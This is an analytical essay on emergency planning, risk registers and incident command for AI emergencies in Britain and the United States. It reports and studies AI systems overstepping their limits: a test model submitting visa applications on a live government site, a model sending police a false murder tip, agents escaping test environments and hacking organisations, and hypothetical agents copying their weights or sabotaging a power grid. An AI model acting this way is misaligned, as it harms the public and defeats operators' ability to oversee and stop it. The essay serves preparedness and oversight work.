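# Incident command, preparedness planning and risk registers for AI emergencies

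## What emergency management is and what counts as an AI emergency

Emergency management is the organised work of preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from emergencies. Europeans more often call it civil protection or resilience. Governments developed it for floods, fires, epidemics and war, and later extended it to cyber-attacks. Since 2024, researchers and officials, mostly in Britain and the United States, have been working out whether it can also cover AI emergencies. These are events involving artificial intelligence that threaten serious harm and need urgent government action beyond routine regulation.

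Americans usually divide emergency management into four phases, a scheme that dates from the National Governors' Association's work in the late 1970s. Mitigation, or prevention, is anything that makes an emergency less likely or less damaging, such as a flood wall or a stricter building code. Preparedness is the planning, training and exercising done beforehand, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) treats as a repeating cycle. Response covers the hours and days of the event itself, and recovery can go on for years. The phases overlap. For example, a town may still be rebuilding after one flood when it decides how high to make the wall against the next. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025) divides the work more finely, listing six abilities in its definition of resilience. It starts with anticipating and assessing a threat, and it counts prevention and mitigation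 separately. It covers events including deliberate attacks and geopolitical instability as well as natural hazards.

Nobody can write a separate plan for every possible emergency, so planners also prepare for the effects that many emergencies share, an approach called all-hazards planning. A storm, a cyber-attack and a burnt-out transformer can each leave a town without electricity. In each case the town needs generators for the hospital, a way to find people who depend on medical equipment at home, and a way to keep everyone else informed. The UK Government says it works this way because it "cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold". It still plans for particular risks, because some need specific responses, such as vaccines in a pandemic. All-hazards planning is useful for AI emergencies because planners can prepare for effects such as a week without card payments even if they don't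 know how an AI system might fail.

### How Britain and the United States organise it

In the UK, every risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment has a lead government department, which plans for that risk and manages it if it happens. For the most serious risks, the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, shares the lead. Roger Hargreaves, who directs its Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee (2026) that ministers added this shared responsibility after Covid (the transcript is uncorrected). In a crisis, ministers, officials and any experts they need meet in a committee called COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms). Most emergencies never reach COBR. Local resilience forums, in which an area's police, fire service, councils and health bodies plan together, deal with emergencies such as a wildfire or a flooded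 high street. The forums are not legal entities, and the Civil Contingencies Act places the duties on their members. Hargreaves argued that creating a new statutory body would only allow those members to pass their responsibilities to it.

In the United States, city and county police, fire and ambulance services respond to emergencies first, usually with a local emergency manager coordinating them. When they run short, the governor can call out the National Guard and borrow people and equipment from other states under a mutual-aid compact. If that is not enough, the governor can ask the President for a disaster declaration under the Stafford Act of 1988, which releases federal money and assistance. FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, then coordinates what the federal agencies send and pays much of the bill, but it does not normally take command away from the state. Responders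 at all these levels use the Incident Command System, a common structure that lets people who have never met work under one chain of command.

Both countries assume that the people nearest an emergency know most about it, and Covid gave some support to that. Dame Angela Eagle, the British security minister, told the National Resilience Committee that central government expected 8,000 or 9,000 people in the Wirral, near Liverpool, to need shielding from the virus. Local groups found that the real number was three or four times higher. She used similar reasoning to argue against a single national emergency organisation, because it would have to prepare for every kind of emergency without specialist knowledge. The argument fits AI less well, because the people nearest an AI incident are often a company's engineers, who belong to no local forum and may work on a different continent from where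 the harm appears.

### Three kinds of AI emergency

The idea of applying emergency management to AI is recent. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats to national security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal capacity in "AI incident response". That year the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also published a preparedness framework, and the research organisation RAND published a report on loss of control. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on the subject, where its staff were still asking whether AI incidents differ from those that existing guidance covers.

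Some AI emergencies do not differ much from other emergencies. People can use AI to attack, for instance by having a model find the weak points in a power company's network. In September 2026 the Florida radio station WDBO carried a story on misuse that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had found over the previous nine months. The users included spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda. Such cases are usually a matter for the company and the police. One would become an emergency if the attackers shut a port or a hospital. Responders would then face a familiar kind of human attacker, though the use of AI would be new to them.

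A different kind of emergency arises when AI that essential services rely on fails without anyone intending harm. For example, an ambulance dispatch system might start sending crews to the wrong addresses, or the software that balances supply and demand on the power grid might give bad forecasts on the coldest night of the year. The Action Plan seems to be mainly about this kind of emergency, judging by the passage that Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted to the NIST workshop in *AI Incident Management*. The passage calls for planning so that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized".

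Finally, an AI system can act outside its operator's control. This has become a practical concern with the spread of agents, AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, for example by running code or filling in web forms. The extreme case is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose system, with possibly catastrophic results. Far more often, an agent oversteps in a limited way and someone closes the session.

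Raunak and Cihon sorted incidents differently, into attacks on AI systems and harm from AI misuse or malfunction, so all three kinds of emergency fall into their second category. That grouping suits technical guidance, but it hides a distinction that matters to emergency planners, because misuse and malfunction call for different people. Police or intelligence officers pursue an attacker, while the operator of a failed service switches to its backup. With a runaway agent, the urgent task is to find whoever can turn it off.

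### What counts as a control incident

The US government gave the agent case a name in October 2026. The definitions come from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, chiefly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The Trump administration writes "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call advanced AI, so the full term is "SI control incident". Such an incident has these elements:

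- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, by which the operator set the scope of the task or kept humans in oversight.

A control incident does not require harm to an outsider, so an agent that escapes a test environment and does nothing further can still have caused one. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

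The word "uninstructed" affects how attacks on an agent are classified. Suppose a criminal hides text in a web page, and an agent reads it as an order and wipes a database. NIST, NSA and CISA treat that as an instructed action, because an adversary gave the instruction, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The rule is sensible for collecting statistics or finding the root cause. It is much less useful as a trigger for an emergency response, because in the first hours responders may be unable to tell whether anybody told the agent to wipe the database.

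In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or the information on it, whereas in a control incident, the source is an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions. But an agent can also exceed its limits without breaching any computer's security. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and the movement of physical machinery as examples.

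In the best-known case so far, a small one, Anthropic had set a test model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, one went in during May and 19 in August, all through the public form. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems.

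Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, and that seems right. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and its task was limited to the practice environment. It is doubtful whether the incident was "significant". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) names no agency, but lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites among several behaviours with "minimal real-world impact". The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, instead called it "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

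It is not clear that this was also a cybersecurity incident, despite the talk of sources and targets. The legal definition that NIST, NSA and CISA cite covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and according to the department there were none. But it also covers violations of law and of acceptable-use policies, so twenty bogus visa applications might well qualify.

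It was not an emergency by any definition. It did not threaten serious harm, and the activity had stopped by the time anyone in government heard about it. But the delay in detecting it is worrying. The first application went in during May, and Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. In July, another of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and by Hoefer's account the company did not detect that until late September either. If an agent were doing damage, two months without detection, let alone four, could make it an emergency.

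### Consequences and source

Responding to an emergency can involve two jobs. One is managing the consequences, which means keeping people alive, warm and informed while things are broken. The other is stopping the source of the damage. Nobody can stop a storm, so only the first job applies, and much of emergency planning developed around events like that.

Suppose an AI agent with access to a grid company's control software causes a power cut by opening circuit breakers across a region, for reasons nobody yet understands. Hospital generators start within seconds. Managers postpone routine operations and arrange fuel deliveries, and the local resilience forum or the county looks after people at home on ventilators. In Britain the energy ministry leads the national response, and in the United States the governor may ask for FEMA's help. All these people can do their jobs without knowing that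 AI was involved, which is the great strength of all-hazards planning.

Then the grid company's engineers close the breakers, and the agent, still running, opens them again. The hospital can cope with a power cut of known length but not indefinitely with one that keeps coming back, and its fuel deliveries now depend on somebody stopping the agent. Several organisations could do part of that. The grid company can cut its control network off from the outside, if it can still run the grid that way. The business that deployed the agent can end the session, the developer can withdraw access to the model, and a cloud provider can shut down the machines. If the agent has managed to copy its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to other computers, a route that NIST, NSA and CISA urge developers to find and restrict, none of these organisations may be able to stop it alone.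 Someone writing a plan for loss of power would have no reason to give any of them the job, or to make an official responsible for working out whose job it is.

Emergency services already stop the sources of emergencies. Fire crews put out fires, and cyber responders throw intruders off networks, so AI needs no wholly new idea of what a response is. But fire crews can go to the fire, and an intruder is on a network that the victim controls, whereas the agent runs on someone else's computer. A British minister could convene COBR within hours of the blackout, but the company able to stop the agent would quite possibly be in California.

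So far the companies have stopped their own systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal tests after the visa applications. After an incident involving one of its own internal research models, OpenAI quarantined the model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because in both cases a willing company restricted its own model or tests without the time pressure of a blackout.

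It is unclear what a government could do if a company refused to act or acted too slowly. The Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that its statement did not make clear what penalties or enforcement would apply. In Britain, Hargreaves told the National Resilience Committee that his team was looking at whether the government needs to be able to step in when a business is "doing something that might lead to an emergency". He was talking about businesses in general, not AI companies specifically, and he described the existing powers as very general.

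Stopping the source can also cause damage. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner described the Trump administration's action against Anthropic in June 2026 as the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. If the agent on the grid ran on a model that ambulance dispatchers also used, withdrawing the model would help restore power but leave the dispatchers without their system. Whoever orders the withdrawal needs to know what else depends on the model, and there may be little time to find out during a blackout.

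## Risk registers, planning and exercises for AI

Someone needs to find out what depends on an AI model before a blackout happens. Whether anyone does is largely determined by which emergencies a government has chosen to prepare for. In Britain, officials set out those choices in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register.

### How the UK register scores a risk

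The department responsible for a risk begins with a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". For river flooding, the scenario is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, after which some homes lack electricity and telephones for several weeks. Planners use the scenario to prepare, but it is not a forecast.

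Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For attacks they use two years, because malicious threats change faster. They base the estimate for accidents and natural hazards on data, modelling and expert judgement. For attacks they weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. They also score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, such as human welfare and essential services, and combine the results into one number. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands:

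| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The likelihood and impact scores determine the risk's position on a five-by-five matrix, and lines extending from the point show how uncertain each score is. A future pandemic, for instance, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. One weakness for AI is that the scale does not distinguish between death tolls above 1,000, so an event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills two million both score 5. Many people who worry about loss of control worry mostly about events closer to the larger figure.

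### Where AI appears

The register covers only acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. The government separately analyses chronic risks, such as climate change, which weaken a country over years, and it counts AI among them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience criticised this classification when the 2023 register came out, pointing out that AI could also make accidents and cyber-attacks worse.

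The 2026 edition has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios. The new ones include a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and two risks to data infrastructure. Official summaries of the changes mention no new entry for an AI system acting outside its operator's control. However, departments must show how AI could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for. A member of Parliament had asked whether the new edition would include loss of control. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister did not promise that it would, but said that the technology ministry's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios.

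The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not assign probabilities to its risks, on the grounds that such scoring works less well for systemic, enduring problems. Its AI chapter covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud and cyber-attacks, and mentions that frontier AI may help someone design a biological weapon, but it has no loss-of-control scenario.

It is reasonable to call AI a chronic risk, just as it is for climate change. But the government also gives floods, heatwaves and wildfires their own acute entries. An agent that keeps cutting off a region's electricity is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, so it meets the government's own definition of an acute risk. The best argument for leaving it out is that officials never meant the register to be complete. They choose scenarios that represent common consequences, and they already have a national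 power cut. That takes care of the hospital generators, but not of finding someone to stop the agent. (The classified assessment may contain such a scenario, since the government keeps some sensitive risks out of the public version.)

### Scoring a loss-of-control scenario

Suppose a department did take the grid agent as its scenario, and power cuts recur for four days until the developer and a cloud provider shut the agent down, killing 60 people and costing the economy £3 billion. (These figures, and the probabilities below, are invented to show the method.) Sixty deaths score 3 and £3 billion scores 4. The government does not publish thresholds for every dimension or a formula for combining them, but the overall impact would probably be 3 or 4. Officials could defend that score because they have real blackouts to learn from, including the one across Spain and Portugal in 2025.

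Likelihood is much harder to estimate. For pandemic flu, British health officials counted three pandemics in the twentieth century, a small but usable base rate, and put the chance at 3% a year. Over five years that is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which scores 4. For the grid agent the count is zero, and agents have existed for so few years that officials can infer very little from it.

They could try breaking the scenario into steps. For example, they might estimate a 25% chance that a British grid company gives an agent this kind of access within five years, a 25% chance that the agent then starts opening breakers without being told to, and a 30% chance that nobody stops it quickly. Multiplied together, these give about 2%, a score of 3. But each figure is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all three are wrong by that much in the same direction, the correct result could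 be as low as 0.07%, in the bottom band, or as high as 51%, in the top one.

It is also unclear which method officials should use. Because nobody instructed the agent, the risk counts as non-malicious and is assessed over five years, although AI changes at least as fast as the threats assessed over two. It might be better to adapt the method for attacks, replacing the attacker's intent with how often agents overstep in tests. Anthropic's tests with visa applications provide some evidence of that rate, but none of how often an agent would overstep if it controlled the grid.

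A likelihood score of 3 would place the agent level with or just above an ordinary regional power failure on the 2025 matrix, while a score of 1 might keep it off the matrix altogether. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, officials included a scenario in the assessments made before the pandemic only if it met a threshold of likelihood. Under a rule like that, the likelihood score, which is the number with the least evidence behind it, could determine whether anyone writes a plan.

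### What Covid did to the register

Covid showed how wrong a risk register can be. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a committee on extreme risks, recalled officials' view that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, some 211,000 had died. The classified assessments were a little less optimistic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the estimated death toll from a new infectious disease other than flu was 200 in the 2014 and 2019 assessments, and 101 to 1,000 in the 2016 assessment. The actual toll was more than 200 times the top of that range.

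Yet officials ranked pandemic flu as the country's most serious civil emergency risk, and their 2019 scenario for it had 820,000 deaths. Their error was to treat flu as the only disease that could reach that scale and to model all others on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The flu scenario left out any countermeasures, while the SARS-based one assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the disease. So nobody prepared for the mass contact tracing that a disease between the two required. Officials had repeatedly written that a national plan for SARS existed, but the inquiry asked for it, never received it and doubted that it had ever existed.

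AI planners could make the same mistake by writing only two scenarios, one in which the developer switches the model off within minutes and there is no emergency, and another in which the model has copied itself everywhere and nothing works. They would then be unprepared for a developer that hesitates for two days or a cloud provider that cannot tell which customer is running the agent.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the inquiry the standard defence of the register. She argued that no government can plan for everything, so it should use risk assessment to identify the capabilities it needs and be ready to adapt them quickly. This is a good argument, and it suits AI. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended in 2021 that impact and preparedness should count for more than likelihood, and the inquiry agreed. A department that can't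 tell whether the likelihood of the grid agent scenario is 0.07% or 51% can still decide that it needs a way to reach the developer at night, because that costs little and would help in many other incidents.

Planners expected a flu plan to overlap considerably with a plan for any other respiratory disease, but when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, it lacked much of what they needed. Planners cannot know whether a capability is adaptable until they have tested it against several scenarios. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry therefore recommended ending the reliance on single worst-case scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in July, says officials are reviewing the method, including the use of multiple scenarios, and will apply the lessons starting in 2027.

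Stating the uncertainty also helps, if people read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to over 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges are too wide to rank the outage against a heatwave. A range that reflected the real uncertainty about the grid agent would span the whole matrix.

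### The preparedness cycle

A register only identifies what to prepare for. FEMA describes preparation as a cycle of planning, organising and equipping, training, exercising, and evaluating and improving.

For the grid agent, planning means working out who could stop it at each point, from the grid company to the cloud provider, and writing down their names and telephone numbers, and what else would fail if they acted. Planners also need to decide how sure an official must be before asking for a shutdown, because nobody will be very sure in the first hours.

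The next step is to organise the people and buy the equipment. The grid company needs staff who can work substations by hand. The government needs engineers with security clearance who can read an agent's logs, and a telephone line that works during a power cut. Lord Arbuthnot warned that a Chancellor asked to take money from schools and hospitals for something that has never happened will probably give "a dusty answer". It should be easier to get money for equipment that would also help in an ordinary cyber-attack.

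Duty officers then need training, though not in how neural networks work. They should know that ending a session may stop one agent while withdrawing a model may stop thousands, and that switching off a machine too early can destroy evidence of what happened. The Cabinet Office has put more than 4,500 civil servants through its crisis management programme since 2023, and could presumably add this material.

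An exercise shows whether the arrangements work. A simple one could be to call the developer's emergency number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to withdraw a model. At the other extreme, Exercise PEGASUS, Britain's largest pandemic exercise, involved central departments, the devolved governments and local resilience forums on three main days.

Evaluation means listing what went wrong, assigning each fault to someone to fix, and testing it again. AI strains this step of the cycle most. The initial findings from PEGASUS fed into a pandemic strategy in March 2026, but the Cabinet Office did not plan to publish the full exercise report until the winter. That delay is acceptable for a pandemic plan, but a plan for shutting down a particular AI model may be useless by then if the grid company has moved to a newer model, perhaps from another developer.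 It would make more sense to repeat the telephone test whenever the company changes models than to wait for the next annual review.

### British, Chinese and American proposals

In September 2025 a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed a framework of anticipation, prevention, preparation and response, modelled on British biosecurity policy. Whittaker notes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for a law firm, that the report covers disruption to critical infrastructure as well as misuse by malicious actors. TIME reported that it also called for new emergency powers over technology companies.

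Biosecurity planners prepare for natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together, because doctors must start treating patients before anyone knows which it was. This is a good model for AI, since responders to an AI incident will often not know the cause either. Biosecurity is a weaker model for stopping the source, because a virus has no owner who can switch it off, as a company can with a model on its servers. A framework for AI therefore needs to cover the owner's role in much more detail than a biosecurity plan would.

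The Chinese proposal builds on an emergency system that already covers AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyber-attacks and epidemics. In September a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. China divides emergency work into prevention, warning, response and recovery, and the paper suggests filling in the first two phases with methods from frontier AI developers. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release and agree in advance what safety measures each result would trigger.

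The two proposals have a lot in common, but China's appears to be further along, since the British think tank was still arguing that the British government lacked the powers to respond. Being on a list is weak evidence of readiness, though, because Britain had pandemics at the top of its list for fifteen years before Covid and was still poorly prepared.

An early American study, by Wasil and colleagues in 2024, considered three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or a user gets round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Since then, the government's ability to detect such threats has probably improved more than its ability to respond. The Future Society, a non-profit, says California, New York and the EU now require reports of AI incidents, and the federal guidance of October 2026 gives American developers a definition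 of a control incident. But The Future Society also says that "reporting is not response", and that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### What an exercise can show

RAND has run an exercise on loss of control of AI, a subject it also covers in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise's scenario, "Robot Insurgency". Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior security advisers. They faced a global cyber-attack by rogue AI agents and had to work out what it meant for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response to the president.

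Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else, so they put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly. Many thought existing capabilities would not be enough. They said that if the attacker was a rogue agent, it had spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI and cyber-attacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance.

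The finding about attribution is more convincing. A tabletop exercise is good at showing where people disagree and what information they lack, and four groups are enough to reveal a problem like this, though not to estimate how common it would be. The pessimism about stopping the agent is harder to interpret, because the exercise's designers had decided how far the agent would spread. Talking through a shutdown can't establish whether the shutdown would work or how likely the attack is. To find out whether it would work, someone has to disconnect a real system, just as engineers test backup generators by cutting the power.

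### Several emergencies at once

The Cabinet Office's progress report is fairly encouraging about preparedness in general. Officials assessed 23 national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results. They also piloted independent panels to examine readiness for crises that affect the whole country. They had little to report on AI. In one paragraph, they mention deepfakes, jobs and social trust, and promise to "continue to explore the challenges".

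Four months later, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called current plans "largely out of date". The committee argued that they deal with a power cut, a cyber-attack or a loss of water, but not with several emergencies that happen together or set each other off. It wanted a cabinet minister solely for resilience and a legal duty on companies and public services to run regular stress tests.

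This criticism is a little harsh, because the government's guide to the 2026 register advises businesses to consider how their plans would work if power and water failed together. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made much the same criticism of earlier risk assessments, and AI makes it stronger. If ambulance dispatchers, a bank and a grid company all rely on one model, a fault in that model can disrupt all three at the same time. Three departments would then each follow a plan that assumed the other two services were working. A useful stress test would therefore make all three organisations work without the model on the same day.

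Local responders would have to cope with the effects of an AI emergency. Since 2024 the government has been assessing how ready local resilience forums are for particular problems, including evacuation, excess deaths, cyber-attacks and the loss of electricity or telecoms. Most of that work would be just as useful if AI were the cause. A fire crew does not need a separate AI plan, but it does need a way to tell real orders from convincing fakes. If its control room uses AI to send out crews, the staff need to have practised sending them out without it.

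## Who takes charge when an AI incident happens

Proposals for AI emergencies tend to cover detecting an incident and shutting a system down in much more detail than who would be in charge. The obvious starting point for deciding that is the Incident Command System (ICS), which American responders already share.

### How the Incident Command System works

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and burned about half a million acres in 13 days. The agencies fighting them had incompatible radios and different names for the same equipment, and when a fire crossed a boundary it was often unclear who was in charge. Congress paid for the FIRESCOPE programme, in which the US Forest Service and Californian fire agencies designed a common structure, the Incident Command System (ICS). In 2004 the federal government made ICS part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS),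 which also covers communications and the sharing of people and equipment. States and cities that want federal preparedness grants have to adopt NIMS. Wikipedia's *Incident Command System* says the use of ICS has spread to active shootings and hazardous-material scenes, among other emergencies.

The first qualified responder to arrive becomes the incident commander, and hands over to someone more senior if the incident grows. The commander sets the objectives and can delegate the rest to four sections. Operations does the hands-on work, such as putting out a fire. Planning tracks the situation and prepares for the next shift, logistics finds people, food and equipment, and finance records costs. At a small incident the commander does all of this alone.

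Each person reports to one supervisor, and each supervisor manages three to seven people, ideally about five, a limit called the span of control. With a span of five, three layers below the commander hold 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 people, so a response can grow quickly without supervisors losing track of their teams.

The planning section writes an incident action plan for each operational period, which often lasts 12 or 24 hours. The plan lists the objectives, who will do what, how responders will communicate and what might hurt them. The section writes the next plan near the end of the period.

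Several organisations often have authority over the same incident. Under unified command, they agree on one set of objectives and one plan, which a single operations chief carries out, but each keeps its own legal powers. At an oil spill, the company responsible normally joins the Coast Guard and the state in unified command, and an AI developer could do the same in an AI incident.

### When it works

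Disaster researchers are less enthusiastic about ICS than the government is. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) studied nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search-and-rescue teams and concluded that ICS is only a partial solution. It worked best when the people using it already belonged to a community, when the tasks were routine to them, and when few new groups and improvised arrangements emerged during the response. Bigley and Roberts (2001) were more positive, but they studied a large Californian fire department, which meets those conditions about as well as any organisation could. Its crews could improvise safely because they knew the structure well.

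People can learn the system during an emergency if it lasts long enough. Moynihan (2008) described a task force fighting a poultry disease in California in 2002–03, whose members learned a good deal from one another over months. In an AI incident, a water engineer and a machine-learning engineer who have probably never spoken before might have only an hour. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote in his abstract for the NIST workshop of May 2026 that recovery needs the engineers who understand the model, and that they may never have taken part in an incident response (NIST, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026).

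### From detection to a report

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can take charge of it. Anthropic took about two months to detect a false murder tip that one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police. It detected the tip in late September and reported it in October, so the reporting delay was at most about five weeks.

Most reporting rules address only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response. Had Anthropic met that deadline, the police would still have had a false tip for two months. Faster detection requires better monitoring, and poor monitoring was common in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls,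 independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped test environments that summer and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

Outsiders can sometimes notice an incident before the developer does. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give affected third parties a way to report control incidents. This is sensible and cheap to set up. In the Philadelphia case, it would have helped only if a detective had suspected that a model wrote the tip.

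California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Sending reports to people who already manage emergencies makes sense, but the law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A false police tip from an AI would probably not qualify unless someone got hurt, and neither would an agent's break-in at a water plant, although emergency managers would most want to hear about a break-in before anyone is harmed.

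Companies object that short deadlines produce bad reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an industry-supported body, warns against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. This is a fair objection to requiring a root cause within a day, but a weak one to requiring a five-minute call to report that an agent is out of control and the cause is unknown.

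The White House's Super Intelligence Force has taken up both disclosure and liability, which affect each other. If an early report would mainly help plaintiffs, a company's lawyers will want to delay it. To encourage prompt reporting, American aviation regulators waive penalties for pilots who promptly report many kinds of unintentional violation. At the NIST workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University recommended confidential submissions alongside mandatory disclosure to a federal database.

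### Deciding that an incident is an emergency

With so many escapes, officials can't convene a crisis team for each one. They need an escalation threshold, a condition agreed in advance that moves an incident to a higher level of response. In July 2025 Somani and colleagues found "no clear thresholds" for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and found that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

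Cybersecurity offers a model. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, sets out the six levels of the federal severity scale:

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Expected to have a measurable impact on, for example, public safety or the economy |
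| 4 | Red | Expected to have significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

Federal agencies treat an incident rated orange or above on the severity scale as significant, and can then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to run the federal response. In the current draft of the national cyber plan, the FBI leads the work against the attacker and CISA gives technical help to the victims. The scale also divides the labour well, because under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, CISA's analysts judge an incident's potential impact and its effects on other sectors, so the agency reporting it doesn't have to. An AI developer likewise knows what its agent did, but has little idea which hospitals depend on a pump the agent switched off.

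To work for AI, the scale would need to score harm and the operator's remaining control separately. As it stands, an agent that has copied its model's weights to an unknown server and then done nothing might score green or yellow, because nobody could point to an expected harm. Yet it may already be much harder to stop than an agent that is visibly breaking things on its developer's own machines.

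Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes three classes of catastrophic loss-of-control incident, based on how drastic the containment must be. Class 0 incidents require measures within a single data centre at most. Class 1 incidents justify substantial restrictions on infrastructure, such as closing a cloud region, and Class 2 incidents justify widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including power. The threshold for each class should roughly match the damage its containment measures would cause.

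Officials should weigh the cost of a shutdown against the damage it would prevent, but the rule compares that cost with the damage already done. Suppose that closing a cloud region would cost $500 million, and that an agent running there has done $20 million of damage but will probably do $2 billion more by morning. Officials who waited for the damage to reach $500 million would act far too late. The damage a shutdown would prevent is much harder to estimate, however. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and admits that the boundaries between its classes are unclear, so a duty officer could not yet use it to make decisions during an incident.

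### The ten key practices

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the closest thing the United States has to official instructions for a control incident. It is voluntary, and it groups ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
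| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

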